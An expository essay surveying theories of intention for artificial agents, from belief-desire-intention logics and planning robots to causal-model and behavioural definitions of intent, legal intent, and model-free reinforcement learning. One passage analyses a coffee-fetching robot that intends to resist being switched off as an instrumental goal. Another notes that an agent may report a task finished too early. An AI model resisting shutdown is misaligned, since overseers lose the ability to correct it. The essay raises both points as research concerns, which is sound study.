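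In one logic of intention, an agent's options are represented as branches in the future. The agent's goals include only some of the branches it believes are open, and its intentions include only some of the branches in its goals. An agent that intends a simple action will attempt it, but the environment determines whether the attempt succeeds.

Rao and Georgeff object that Cohen and Levesque's agents must adopt as a goal anything they believe to be inevitable. If such an agent believes that the sun will rise tomorrow, the sun rises in every world it can select, so sunrise is one of its goals. Rao and Georgeff's own logic avoids this by letting goals and intentions include worlds that the agent does not believe possible. The dental patient can have a goal world in which the filling doesn't hurt, so pain is not among her goals, however firmly she believes that it will come. The device is rather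 artificial, but it works even if she never changes her mind. However, Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that their agents still intend every logical truth, which is an odd result.

### A robot waters the tomatoes

Programmers had begun to build such agents before these logics appeared. *Reasoning and Planning In Dynamic Domains* (Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers, 1987) describes a mobile robot that represented its beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly, so it could reason about them. A related program, the Procedural Reasoning System, was first applied to detecting faults on the Space Shuttle.

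The garden robot can illustrate how this kind of program works if we give it wheels, a water tank and a library of plans written by its programmer. Each plan lists its purpose, the conditions for using it, and its steps. The program repeats a cycle.

First, a sensor reports that the tomato bed is dry, and the robot adds this to its beliefs. Since it has the goal of keeping the bed moist, it searches the library for plans that would help. It finds one for filling the tank from the rain barrel and another for filling it from the tap.

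Next it deliberates. The barrel is closer, so it selects that plan and adds "water the tomatoes using the barrel" to its list of intentions. It then drives to the barrel, the first step of the plan. On the way it receives a request to carry fertiliser in the tank. The request conflicts with an intention already on the list, so it rejects the request without comparing the benefits.

When the robot arrives, the barrel is empty. It updates its beliefs again and finds that this plan can't continue. It drops the plan but keeps the intention to water the tomatoes, so it picks another plan from the library and drives to the tap. Once the sensor reports wet soil, the robot deletes the intention. It would also do so if rain wet the soil first.

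The entry on the list does the three jobs Bratman gives to intentions. It settles what the robot will do, so the robot doesn't compare its options again at every step. It filters out the fertiliser, and it prompts a search for new means when the barrel turns out to be empty.

### When should an agent give up?

The robot needs a rule for when to drop an intention, and Rao and Georgeff compare three. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops the intention when it no longer believes success is possible. An open-minded agent keeps the intention only while the outcome is still one of its goals. If the robot believes every water source has run dry, it will stop trying to water the tomatoes if it is single-minded, but not if it is blindly committed. If the owner decides to let the tomatoes die and changes the robot's goals while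 watering is still possible, only an open-minded robot will drop the intention.

| Commitment | All the water runs out | The goal changes |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Keeps trying | Keeps trying |
| Single-minded | Gives up | Keeps trying |
| Open-minded | Gives up | Gives up |

The open-minded robot gives up when the water runs out because Rao and Georgeff require an agent to believe that its goals are achievable. They also suggest that an agent could be open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means. Such a robot could abandon the tomatoes but would not keep comparing the barrel with the tap. Cohen and Levesque's strictest agents, which they call fanatical, correspond to single-minded agents whose beliefs are true. In a looser version of their theory, an agent may also drop a goal when it believes that some other specified condition holds.

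Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe that it has succeeded, given that no intention lasts forever. They point out that the proof never uses the connection between intention and action, so it holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions, which is the same problem as in the case of Kohl on Everest. They therefore prove another result about single-minded agents that perform only intended actions and keep their beliefs about what those actions make possible.

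### Testing bold and cautious agents

None of these rules specifies how often an agent should stop to reconsider its plan. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this in a version of Tileworld, a simulated grid with obstacles. The agent earns points by reaching holes, which appear at random, last for a limited time and vary in value. Kinny and Georgeff measured each agent's effectiveness as its score divided by the maximum it could have scored. They varied how fast the world changed, how long planning took and how committed the agents were to their plans. A bold agent finished its whole plan before reconsidering, a cautious one reconsidered after every step, and others fell in between.

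Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time on planning. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents did better, because they noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared or a better one had appeared.

Suppose a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and planning takes two. A bold agent plans once and arrives after 2 + 10 = 12 units. A cautious agent plans before every step and takes 10 × (2 + 1) = 30 units. If the hole lasts for 20 units, only the bold agent reaches it in time. But if the hole vanishes after five units, the bold agent keeps walking for another seven, while the cautious agent finds out the next time it plans.

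Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that reconsidered in response to particular events, such as their target disappearing or a nearer hole appearing. These did better than agents that ignored such events until they had finished their plans. People often treat their plans similarly. The traveller reconsiders going to Lisbon if the airline cancels her flight, rather than every hour.

These results support Bratman's claim that commitment is useful to agents with limited time to think. They also suggest that the best level of commitment depends on how fast the world changes as well as on the agent. Other researchers later replicated and extended this work, and again found that the environment strongly affected how useful it was for agents to filter out options that conflicted with their plans. None of this settles whether the agents have intentions, since a rule such as "replan every four steps"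 could improve a program's score whether or not its plan counts as an intention.

### An intention or a variable with that name?

Bratman identifies intentions by what they do, and the entry in the garden robot's list does the same things. If someone deletes the entry when the robot is halfway to the barrel, the robot stops going there to water the tomatoes. If someone adds an entry, the robot starts looking for a way to carry it out. The entry is also the kind of inner cause that an investigator following Davidson would look for. Creel quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who held that it is legitimate to ascribe intentions to a machine when doing so "expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person".

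Others think a program seems to have intentions mostly because part of it is named "intentions". In 1976 the American computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked programmers who named parts of their programs after mental abilities and then credited the programs with those abilities. He suggested replacing the names with meaningless codes to see how impressive the programs still looked. If we rename the robot's list of intentions "G0034", it becomes much less tempting to say that the robot intends to save the tomatoes.

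But the renamed list still blocks the fertiliser and sends the robot to the tap. McDermott's test is effective against a program in which a variable called "intention" has no effect, but much less effective against one in which that variable controls what happens next.

A more serious doubt concerns rationality. Someone who intends to be in Lisbon and at home on the same evening has made a mistake and can recognise it. The robot's filter prevents conflicting entries, so the robot may never be able to make that mistake or correct it. This counts against the robot having intentions if intending involves answering to standards of consistency, but not if those standards only describe how a well-functioning planner works. The robot seems to have at least a minimal version of what Bratman describes, though it is a further question whether the entry is about tomatoes for the robot or only for the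 programmer who wrote it.

### Stored intentions and language models

In the garden robot, the program that stores the intentions also enforces them. Programmers can combine this arrangement with a neural network that handles language. *Eva* (Cohen and Galescu, 2023) describes a dialogue system that follows the 1990 rules for forming and dropping intentions. Its neural network, a fine-tuned language model, translates what a user says into logical formulas. A separate planner then works out what the user is trying to do, looks for obstacles, and plans what the system should do or say about them.

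In their example, a user asks whether there are any Covid vaccination centres nearby. Eva infers that the user probably wants to be vaccinated, asks a pharmacy whether it has the vaccine, and then asks the user how old she is. The user asks why. Eva explains that it has to check whether she is eligible, apologises for asking again, and repeats the question. Eva keeps its intention to find out her age after the interruption because she still hasn't told it.

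Eva's answer to "why?" is also unusually trustworthy, because it comes from the plan that led Eva to ask the question. This reliability requires someone to first describe the relevant actions and rules in a formal language. Cohen and Galescu contrast Eva with ordinary commercial chatbots, in which an "intent" is usually a category of user request, such as booking a table, with blanks for the details.

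Many language-model agents of 2025 and 2026 store their plans in a looser form. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can write a to-do list, consult it as they work and check off finished items. The list can carry a plan across hundreds of steps. It resembles Bratman's partial plans in that it prompts the model to work out how to complete each item.

The list doesn't by itself make the agent keep to the plan, because the model reads it as text along with everything else and may follow it, rewrite it or ignore it. Some designs add a conventional program that gives the model each item only when the previous one is finished. This fixes the order of the work, but if the program relies on the model to report that an item is finished, the model can still move on too early. A researcher could test how much a list constrains an agent by changing an item halfway through a task, without changing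 the user's request, and seeing whether the agent's next actions change to match. If they don't, the list only records the plan, and something else keeps the agent to it.

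## Can an intention be defined from an agent's causal model?

A programmer can find the garden robot's intentions by reading its list, but most trained AI systems keep no such list. Another family of definitions therefore starts from the choice and treats an intended outcome as a reason for making it. The test is counterfactual and asks whether the agent would still have acted as it did if the outcome had been going to happen anyway. Anscombe's man at the pump would stop if the tank were going to fill anyway, but he would keep pumping if only the noise were going to happen anyway. Applying the test requires a causal model of the decision that includes the agent's options, the effects it expects and the utility it attaches to them.

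### Acting to affect an outcome

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, developed this idea as part of a theory of blame. They represent an agent's state of mind as a probability for each way the world might work and a utility for each way things might turn out.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first define intended actions. An agent intended an action if it performed the action, had at least one other option, and expected no other option to do better. An epileptic doesn't intend a seizure, because he has no other option. In an example from Davidson, a climber could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion, and the thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that he had no alternative at that moment, so he didn't intend to let go.

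This definition assumes that agents maximise expected utility, so it has difficulty with a smoker who lights up against his own judgement. If his utilities match his judgement, he picked the worse option, and the definition implies that he did not intend to smoke. That is hard to believe, because he bought the cigarettes.

Their account of intended outcomes is more useful. In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Sibella will have lunch with his cousin Rufus, who stands between Louis and an inheritance. Suppose Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, he doesn't care about Sibella, and nobody will catch him. Planting the bomb earns him 100. If Rufus were going to die anyway, doing nothing would also earn 100, and Louis would have no reason to plant it. If Sibella were going to die anyway, doing nothing would still earn 0. Louis therefore intends to affect whether Rufus dies,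 but not whether Sibella does.

Now suppose that each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. If we tested one outcome at a time, we would conclude that he intends neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead look for a minimal set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make some alternative at least as good as the action chosen. A set is minimal if no smaller set within it would be enough. Here the two deaths form a minimal set, so Louis intends to affect both. In the original case the pair isn't minimal, because Rufus's death is enough by itself.

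An agent can act to affect something and get a result it didn't want. Suppose a surgeon removes part of a patient's lung to treat cancer, and the patient dies. The surgeon acted to affect whether the patient lived, but didn't intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a definition of intending to *bring about* a particular outcome, meaning a particular value of a variable. The agent must intend to affect the variable, consider that outcome possible given the action, and expect no other possible value to be better. Under this definition, the surgeon intended to cure the patient. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that we often say "hopes" rather than "intends" when the odds are poor, as when someone buys a lottery ticket.

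### The choice of variables

These verdicts depend on which variables the model contains. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track that loops back to the main track. One person is standing on the side track, and only hitting that person will stop the trolley before it reaches the five. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, someone who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death, because the collision stops the trolley. If one variable represents both, they intend the death too.

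This is the problem of closeness that Terror Bomber raised. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using the single variable if the agent can't imagine the collision without the death. This rule is sensible for people, but for a machine it makes the answer depend on how finely its model divides events.

The definition gives a stranger result in another of their examples. Studying costs a student 1, good grades are worth 10 to her, and the job that follows from good grades is worth another 10, so studying earns her 19. If she doesn't study, guaranteeing the job gives her only 10, but guaranteeing the grades gives her 20, because the job follows. The grades are enough by themselves, so by the definition she intends to get good grades but doesn't intend to get a job, although she values both equally. The problem disappears if we add a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give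 her, because the accomplishment and the job then form a minimal set. But whether she intends to get a job should not depend on whether the model includes that variable.

### Which alternatives count?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give an example in which it is a mistake to compare an action with everything else the agent could have done. Daniel, a philanthropist, gains 1 for every school or clinic he supports and loses 1 in overheads if he runs any programme. Programme 1 supports five schools and four clinics and is worth 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. Programme 2 supports two schools and five clinics and is worth 6. He picks programme 1, apparently to help both schools and clinics.

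If five schools were sure to get support whatever he did, programme 2 would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, and he would switch to it. Since guaranteeing the schools is enough to make him switch, we would have to say that he doesn't intend to affect the clinics. We get a better result if we compare programme 1 only with doing nothing. Doing nothing would be worth 5 if the schools were guaranteed, 4 if the clinics were, and 9 if both were. Only guaranteeing both makes doing nothing worth more than programme 1, which is worth 8, so he intends to affect both.

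For this reason, the definition includes a *reference set* of alternatives to compare the action with. The set often contains only a default, such as doing nothing, but it can include what society would consider the right thing to do. Suppose a man saves George when he could have saved Tom and Jim instead, but would have ruined his new shoes. Compared with doing nothing, he intends to save George. If the set includes saving Tom and Jim, he also intends to spare his shoes. This is a good argument for letting the set vary, because a selfish reason may show up only when we compare what someone did with what he ought to have done.

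The drawback is that the intention behind a choice depends on which alternative it is compared with. A man is offered two jobs that each pay $1,000, one that would impress his girlfriend and one that would please his parents, and he takes the first. If his choice is compared with not working, he intends to earn the money and impress her, but if it is compared with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her. This resembles Peet's view that a person intends one thing *rather than* another.

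### Guaranteeing the outcome under another action

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) built on this work in *The Reasons that Agents Act* to get a definition they could apply to machine learning. In the definition's simplest form, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action, once guaranteed to cause the same outcome, would be just as good for the agent.

In their first example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the money is worth 10 to him, losing the garage costs him 4, and he doesn't care about the car, then setting the fire is worth 6 and leaving the garage alone is worth 0. If he were guaranteed the money without a fire, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10 and he would choose that instead, so he intends to get the money. If the car were guaranteed to be destroyed without a fire,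 leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0 and he would still set the fire, so the car's destruction is a side effect.

If Bob dislikes Alice and losing her car pleases him by 2, the fire is worth 8 to him. Guaranteeing the money still gives him a better option, worth 10, so the loss of the car is a welcome side effect. If it pleases him by 5, the fire is worth 11, and only guaranteeing both the money and the loss of the car gives him a better option, so he intends both. The change comes when his pleasure exceeds 4, the amount by which the fire itself reduces the value of his outcome. This seems like the right threshold because it is also the point at which he would start the fire for the sake of the car alone.

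The definition also covers means. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has to get beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. A policy that leaves out getting the beans normally produces no coffee, but it would be just as good as the robot's own policy if the beans were sure to be there, so the robot intends to get the beans. The same reasoning applies to every other necessary step, so the robot also intends to resist being switched off, even though its only goal is coffee. AI safety researchers call such aims instrumental goals, and worry that an agent with a harmless final goal may adopt harmful instrumental ones.

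Chisholm's story of a man who accidentally runs over his uncle on the way to kill him shows that it matters whose causal model we use. Hitting the pedestrian kills the uncle, but in the driver's own model the pedestrian is someone else, so hitting him doesn't cause the uncle's death. Ward and colleagues use the agent's own model, so on their definition the man doesn't intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian. He doesn't intend the pedestrian's death either, because it is no use to him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reach the same verdict because he would have preferred not to hit the pedestrian and so never intended the action.

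### The full definition

Agents sometimes get what they want by luck. In another example from Ward and colleagues, a spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. Sometimes a signal fails to arrive and the submarine chooses a direction at random. If it happens to head for the minefield, the spy is pleased but did not bring this about. Ward and colleagues therefore attach intentions to *settings*, where a setting is one complete way in which everything outside the model might turn out. The main condition is:

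E_π[U] ≤ E_π′[U, with Y fixed as under π in W]

Here π is the policy the agent follows, π′ is an alternative from the reference set, U is total utility, and E is the expected value given the agent's beliefs. Y is a set of variables that includes the outcome we are asking about, and W lists the settings in which we fix each of those variables.

The left side is what the agent expects from its own policy, π. On the right side, the agent follows the alternative policy, but in the listed settings the variables in Y take the values they would have had under π. If the right side is at least as large, guaranteeing those outcomes removes the agent's reason to prefer π. The minimality condition requires that no smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies the inequality. Without this condition, Bob would always count as intending to destroy Alice's car, because guaranteeing both the money and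 the car's destruction also makes leaving the garage alone the better option.

### A recommender and its alternatives

Ward and colleagues apply the definition to a program that recommends videos. The user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and the program can observe her preference. She watches any video that matches her preference and any video that is addictive. The program scores 1 if she watches and 0 if she doesn't. Suppose its policy is to always show addictive videos, which scores 1.

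The first alternative is to always show comedy, which earns 0.5 because she watches only when she prefers comedy. If we guarantee that she also watches when she prefers drama, it earns 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The condition holds with the guarantee, since 1 ≤ 1, and fails without it, so the program intends her to watch when she prefers drama. On this comparison, the program doesn't intend her to watch when she prefers comedy, because she would have watched the comedy anyway.

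Now suppose the only alternative is to show her whatever she prefers. This policy already earns 1, so the condition holds even if we guarantee no outcomes. The smallest set of outcomes that satisfies the condition is therefore the empty set, so nothing counts as intended.

| Only alternative | What it earns | When the program intends her to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Always comedy | 0.5 | When she prefers drama |
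| Always drama | 0.5 | When she prefers comedy |
| Whatever she prefers | 1 | Never |

The last verdict is defensible, because wanting her to watch doesn't explain why the program chose addictive content over content she would have liked. Both would have kept her watching. But a regulator who asks whether the program meant to keep people watching could get either answer by choosing which alternatives to compare.

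The two definitions can also disagree when the reference set contains several alternatives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare an action with the best of its alternatives, so if any alternative is equally good, the agent has no intended outcomes. Bratman's shopper, choosing between two equally attractive bookshops, would intend no outcome by going to one of them unless we left the other out of the comparison. Ward and colleagues require only that the condition hold for some alternative. If we then judge minimality against that same alternative, comparing going to the shop with staying at home is enough to show that she intends to get a book.

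Ward and colleagues' definition works better than Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's in another version of the recommender example. Suppose the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which earns the program more than anything else, and the program can't affect when this happens. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that an agent intends to bring about the best outcome it considers possible. This implies that the program intends her to "watch" while asleep, but doesn't intend her to watch when its choice of video keeps her watching. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the program intends her to watch only in the second case, which is surely correct.

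### What an agent can intend

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in the agent's own model. Roughly, a decision is an actual cause if the outcome happened and a different decision would have prevented it, perhaps with some other facts held as they were. The proof assumes that the model has no causal loops and that the outside influences on its variables are independent of one another. An agent therefore can't intend an outcome that it believes it can't affect. But a decision can also be an actual cause of an outcome the agent doesn't intend, as Bob's decision is of the damage to the car.

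This exclusion may go too far. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, and Billy would have broken it with his rock if she hadn't. Her throw is still an actual cause because, given that Billy didn't throw, the bottle would have survived without it. But if she knows Billy would have thrown, the bottle breaks in her model whatever she does, so under this definition she doesn't intentionally cause it to break. One could reply that a rational Suzy must have thrown for some other reason, such as wanting to be the one who broke it. That reply is fair for ideally rational agents, but perhaps not for children.

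The problem gets worse with several agents. Ward and colleagues' models are related to work by Lewis Hammond and co-authors on causality in games, where each agent has its own decisions and utilities. To test what one agent intends in a game, we can hold the other agents' policies fixed. If the two soldiers who fire at a prisoner are each certain that the other will fire and hit, the prisoner dies whatever either one does. By this test, neither soldier intentionally causes his death, even if both want him dead. If one soldier thinks the other might miss, he intends the death only in the settings where the other does miss. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner notice a similar problem with blame among fishermen who each expect the others to overfish, and suggest treating the group as a single agent that could have acted differently.

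Another result, proved under the same assumptions as before, is that an agent can intend an outcome only if arrows in the diagram lead from its decision to that outcome and from there to its utility. This lets us rule out some intentions by looking at the diagram. Conversely, whenever a diagram contains such a path, the agent intends the outcome under some equations and probabilities, but we can't tell from the diagram alone whether the actual ones are among them.

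The garden robot's sprinkler wets the grass and uses water. Both effects change the robot's utility, so both pass the diagram test. The robot's policy of running the sprinkler only after dry nights earns a utility of 8.6, while leaving it off earns 3.0. If we guarantee wet grass after dry nights, leaving the sprinkler off earns 10, which is more than 8.6, so the robot intends to wet the grass on those mornings. If we guarantee that the same amount of water is used, leaving it off earns only 3.0 − 1.4 = 1.6, so the robot does not intend to use water, even though water use passes the diagram test.

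Tom Everitt and colleagues had already found the same diagram test for what they call an *instrumental control incentive*. An agent has such an incentive over a variable if controlling that variable separately from the other effects of its decision would matter to the agent. Unlike an intention, which concerns why an agent chose its policy, an incentive concerns what an optimal policy could gain, so a designer can look for incentives before knowing what policy the agent will learn.

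### Intentions from behaviour

Researchers can rarely observe directly what an AI system believes or values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition of intention that doesn't require knowing the system's goals. Under this definition, a system intends an outcome if it changes its policy once someone guarantees that outcome, subject to the same minimality condition.

The behavioural definition provably agrees with the original one under two assumptions. The system must choose an optimal policy under every possible intervention on the model, and it must prefer its policy to the alternative only when that policy is better. If guaranteeing an outcome makes the two policies equally good, the system must therefore switch to the alternative. The observer must also have the same causal model as the system.

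Real systems are unlikely to be optimal under every intervention, and the behavioural definition counts many systems that aren't as having intentions. For example, a sprinkler with a moisture sensor would count as intending to wet the grass, because it stays off if someone else has wet it. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very wide range of systems, and consider it more appropriate the more a system resembles a rational agent. Dennett would probably accept that too. Ward and colleagues, among others, have used definitions of this kind to test trained systems.

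### Requirements from the law

In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) starts from criminal law because courts will probably have to judge harmful algorithms before anyone has written new laws for them. He sets out seven requirements for a definition of intent, and Ward and colleagues compare their own definition with these requirements.

| Ashton's requirement | The definition by Ward and colleagues |
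|---|---|
| The agent must know that its action can cause the result | Meets it |
| The result need not be likely | Meets it, since any probability above zero will do |
| The agent's own beliefs determine what it could foresee | Meets it |
| Intent does not depend on success | Meets it, since intent depends on beliefs |
| An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means | Meets it, as with the coffee robot |
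| An agent can indirectly intend side effects | Does not cover them |
| Intending a future result requires a commitment to act | Meets it, if choosing a policy is a commitment |

Several of these requirements come from cases in which a looser definition would let someone escape blame. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss must still count as intending to kill if he hits, because otherwise anyone could attempt long shots with impunity. In a 1960 English case, a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption. Corrupting the mayor was his means to that end, and the court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official, despite his good motive.

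The law departs most from formal definitions in its requirement about side effects. Someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance may have no wish to kill the passengers, but he knows they will almost certainly die if it explodes. Lawyers call this *oblique intent*, and in some cases it is enough for murder. English juries may infer it only if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and the defendant knew this. Under later proposals, juries would consider what would happen if the defendant succeeded in his purpose, so that he couldn't escape liability by using an unreliable bomb. Some lawyers would make an exception for anyone whose purpose is to prevent the harm, such as a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing the fall will cause serious injury.

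Bob knew that the fire would destroy Alice's car, so he obliquely intended to destroy it. Ashton expects that algorithms will more often do criminal harm as a side effect than as an aim, because they can pursue a single objective without common sense. He also points out that a court can establish oblique intent without working out exactly what the algorithm was aiming at. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) proposes extending two existing counterfactual definitions of intent to cover such side effects, without requiring knowledge of the agent's utilities.

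It seems best to keep both direct intent, which concerns why the agent acted, and oblique intent, which concerns the side effects it knowingly accepted. A company that tested its software only for direct intent could approve a program that would burn down a street to collect the insurance on one garage.

### Inferring a purpose from data

So far, we have assumed that we know there is an agent and which variable it controls. Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, try to infer both from data, without assuming that the agent is rational.

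In the main example, the weather and a heater both affect the temperature of a room, and nothing in the causal model connects the weather to the heater. Yet in the data, the heater is on whenever the weather is bad, so the room is always warm. Either the model is missing an arrow or someone is adjusting the heater to keep the room warm.

Compagno and Zennaro represent the second possibility with two linked copies of the model, one describing what would have happened if nobody had intervened and the other describing what did happen. An arrow runs from the temperature in the first copy to the heater in the second, because the agent turns on the heater when the room would otherwise be cold. The weather affects that temperature, which explains why the heater's state depends on the weather.

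One proposal is to use experiments to find out which effect an agent is after. Smoking causes both pleasure and tar deposits in the lungs. If smokers quit when we take away the pleasure but keep smoking when we take away the tar, they smoke for the pleasure. Ward and colleagues would instead guarantee smokers the pleasure even without a cigarette and see whether they still smoked.

Their method relies on strong assumptions. The agent must know the true causal structure and act before circumstances change. The proofs cover only very simple models, with two causes of one effect or two effects of one cause. The method can't detect an agent that happens to set the heater exactly as it would have been set anyway. If we don't already know how the heater works, we can't tell from the data whether a person or a thermostat is controlling it.

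Compagno and Zennaro object to models that include intention as a variable. If the temperature affects the intention, which affects the heater, which affects the temperature, the causes form a cycle. They make the same complaint about models with decision and utility variables, citing Ward and colleagues as an example. This seems mistaken, because Ward and colleagues' diagrams contain no cycles. The outcome matters to the decision only when the agent compares policies, and no arrow in the diagrams represents that comparison.

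### What the definitions leave out

All of these definitions concern the intention with which an agent acts. Ward and colleagues restrict theirs to a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. They argue that choosing a policy accounts for commitment, because the policy determines what the agent will do later.

But a policy is not a plan in Bratman's sense. It already gives an action for every situation, so there are no details to fill in, and the definition doesn't require the agent to stick to it. Suppose the woman who is going to Lisbon on Friday recalculated her whole week every morning and happened to get the same answer each time. Under the definition, she would have the same intentions as someone who decided on Monday and stopped thinking about it.

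Bratman's video game with the two linked targets shows another difference. Playing both games wins the reward with probability 0.42, and playing neither wins nothing. To make playing neither just as good, we have to guarantee a hit on target 1 when only the first missile is on course, and a hit on target 2 when only the second is. Those two cases account for the whole 0.42, so under Ward and colleagues' definition the player intentionally causes whichever hit he gets. The two hits don't conflict, because they occur in different settings. The definition neatly avoids Bratman's conclusion that the player intends neither hit, but only because it doesn't require intentions to fit together into a single plan.

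The definitions also have trouble with a reason that an agent has but doesn't act on. Suppose the woman would also like to hear the busker but opens the window only because she is hot. Cool air has a utility of 5 for her, the music 3, and the act of opening the window −1, so opening it gives her 7 in total. If cool air were guaranteed, keeping the window closed would give her only 5, so the definition based on her beliefs and utilities implies that she also intends to hear the music. The behavioural version does better because we could cool the room and see whether she still opens the window. If she doesn't, the music was not enough to make her act, whatever her utilities imply. A calculation from an agent's beliefs and utilities identifies the reasons an ideally rational agent would have acted on, which may not be the reasons the actual agent acted on.

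## Does an agent need a causal model in order to intend anything?

Under definitions based on causal models, an agent's intentions depend on what it expects each option to cause. But many trained systems don't seem to expect anything in particular. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually favours actions that led to more reward. A *model-based* learner has a model of how its actions change the world and uses it to plan. A *model-free* learner has no such model and stores only a policy for choosing actions or a value for each action in each situation.

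A programmer could make the garden robot model-based or model-free. The model-based robot represents that the sprinkler wets the grass, that wet grass brings a reward of 10 and that running the sprinkler brings a penalty of 2. Each morning it calculates the value of turning the sprinkler on or leaving it off. The model-free robot stores four values that it learned by trial and error. After a dry night, they are 8 for "on" and 0 for "off"; after rain, they are 8 for "on" and 10 for "off". It picks the option with the higher value. Both robots run the sprinkler after a dry night and leave it off after rain.

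The two robots respond differently when someone cuts the pipe. If we tell the model-based robot that the pipe is cut, it calculates that running the sprinkler after a dry night now earns −2, and it leaves the sprinkler off. The model-free robot can't use this information. Suppose it moves a stored value halfway towards each new reward. Its value for "on" after a dry night falls from 8 to 3, then to 0.5, then to −0.75, so it stops running the sprinkler only after three useless mornings, or never if its makers froze the values at the end of training.

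### Why intending seems to require a causal belief

Acting for the sake of an outcome seems to involve some view about what causes it, as Anscombe's example of the man at the pump illustrated. The model-free robot has no view about grass, since none of its four numbers represents grass.

An agent also intends some effects of its action and not others. The model-free robot's value of 8 combines 10 for wet grass and minus 2 for water, and the robot doesn't represent them separately. We can infer from the model-based robot's beliefs that it waters to wet the grass and that using water is a side effect. To tell the two apart for the model-free robot, we have to look at the reward function, which the programmer wrote and the robot doesn't consult when it acts.

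Bratman's account of planning gives another reason to think an agent needs a causal model to intend anything. An agent that intends an end looks for means to it, which requires some record of what leads to what. With a table of values, the robot can look up the best action in every situation it met in training, but it can't work out a new route to the same end.

But these arguments do not require the agent to have a full causal model. A visitor who knows only that the green button starts the sprinkler can intend to water the lawn, and she needs no causal diagram or probabilities to do so. The most defensible version of the view is that an agent who intends an outcome must represent that the specific action it takes may bring the outcome about, and must act partly because it represents this.

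### Intention as a habit

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that even this requirement is too strict. They use Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast and effortless, and System 2, which is slow and analytical. A model-free agent only looks up what to do, so it resembles a person who uses System 1 alone. People do most things this way, and many philosophers accept that habitual actions are intentional, but little of what people do would count as intentional if planning were necessary.

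Ashton and Franklin then take a definition from the legal philosopher Antony Duff, which doesn't mention planning. Someone acts with the intention of bringing about X if she wants X, believes that the action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a reward for X can stand in for wanting it. During training, the agent became more likely to choose an action if it led to X more often, and this learned tendency can stand in for the belief. The agent now acts on a policy shaped by that experience, so it acts because of the "belief".

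Whether model-free systems can intend anything has practical consequences in law. Competition law often prohibits conduct meant to drive rivals out of business, and fraud usually requires an intention to deceive. If model-free systems can't have intentions, such laws can't apply to them. The law also doesn't excuse people merely for acting without reflection. Someone who kills after being provoked may be less culpable but isn't innocent, whereas someone who acts in his sleep may be innocent.

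Ashton and Franklin concede that they may be "stretching belief too far", since a model-free agent can't predict what its action will do. They therefore suggest another of Duff's tests, under which an agent intends an effect if it would regard the action as a failure without that effect. Many model-free agents store an expected reward, so we could look for something like disappointment. When the pipe is cut, the robot expects a reward of 8 and gets −2, a shortfall of 10.

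But we can't tell from the shortfall what the robot was disappointed about. If the pipe were intact and the cost of water rose from 2 to 12, the grass would get wet and the robot would again receive −2, which would count as a failure even though the outcome it supposedly intended had happened. To find out which effect matters, someone has to examine the reward function or retrain the robot under different conditions.

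The comparison with human habits is also weaker than it looks. Ashton and Franklin rely on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who holds that a habitual action can be intentional without a conscious intention at the time, but only if the agent consciously formed a relevant intention at some point. The robot never formed one, whereas someone who unlocks her office door from habit once learned what the key was for and can still explain it.

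Ashton and Franklin allow in the end that a model-free agent may count as intentional, but only when we consider it together with its training environment. This is a large concession because it places the causal information in the agent's history rather than in the agent.

### Agents that would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) deliberately take a similar approach in *Discovering Agents*, defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

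Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can choose to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. We can then change how slippery the ice is, or where the cheese is likely to be, and see whether the mouse chooses differently.

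| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Left |
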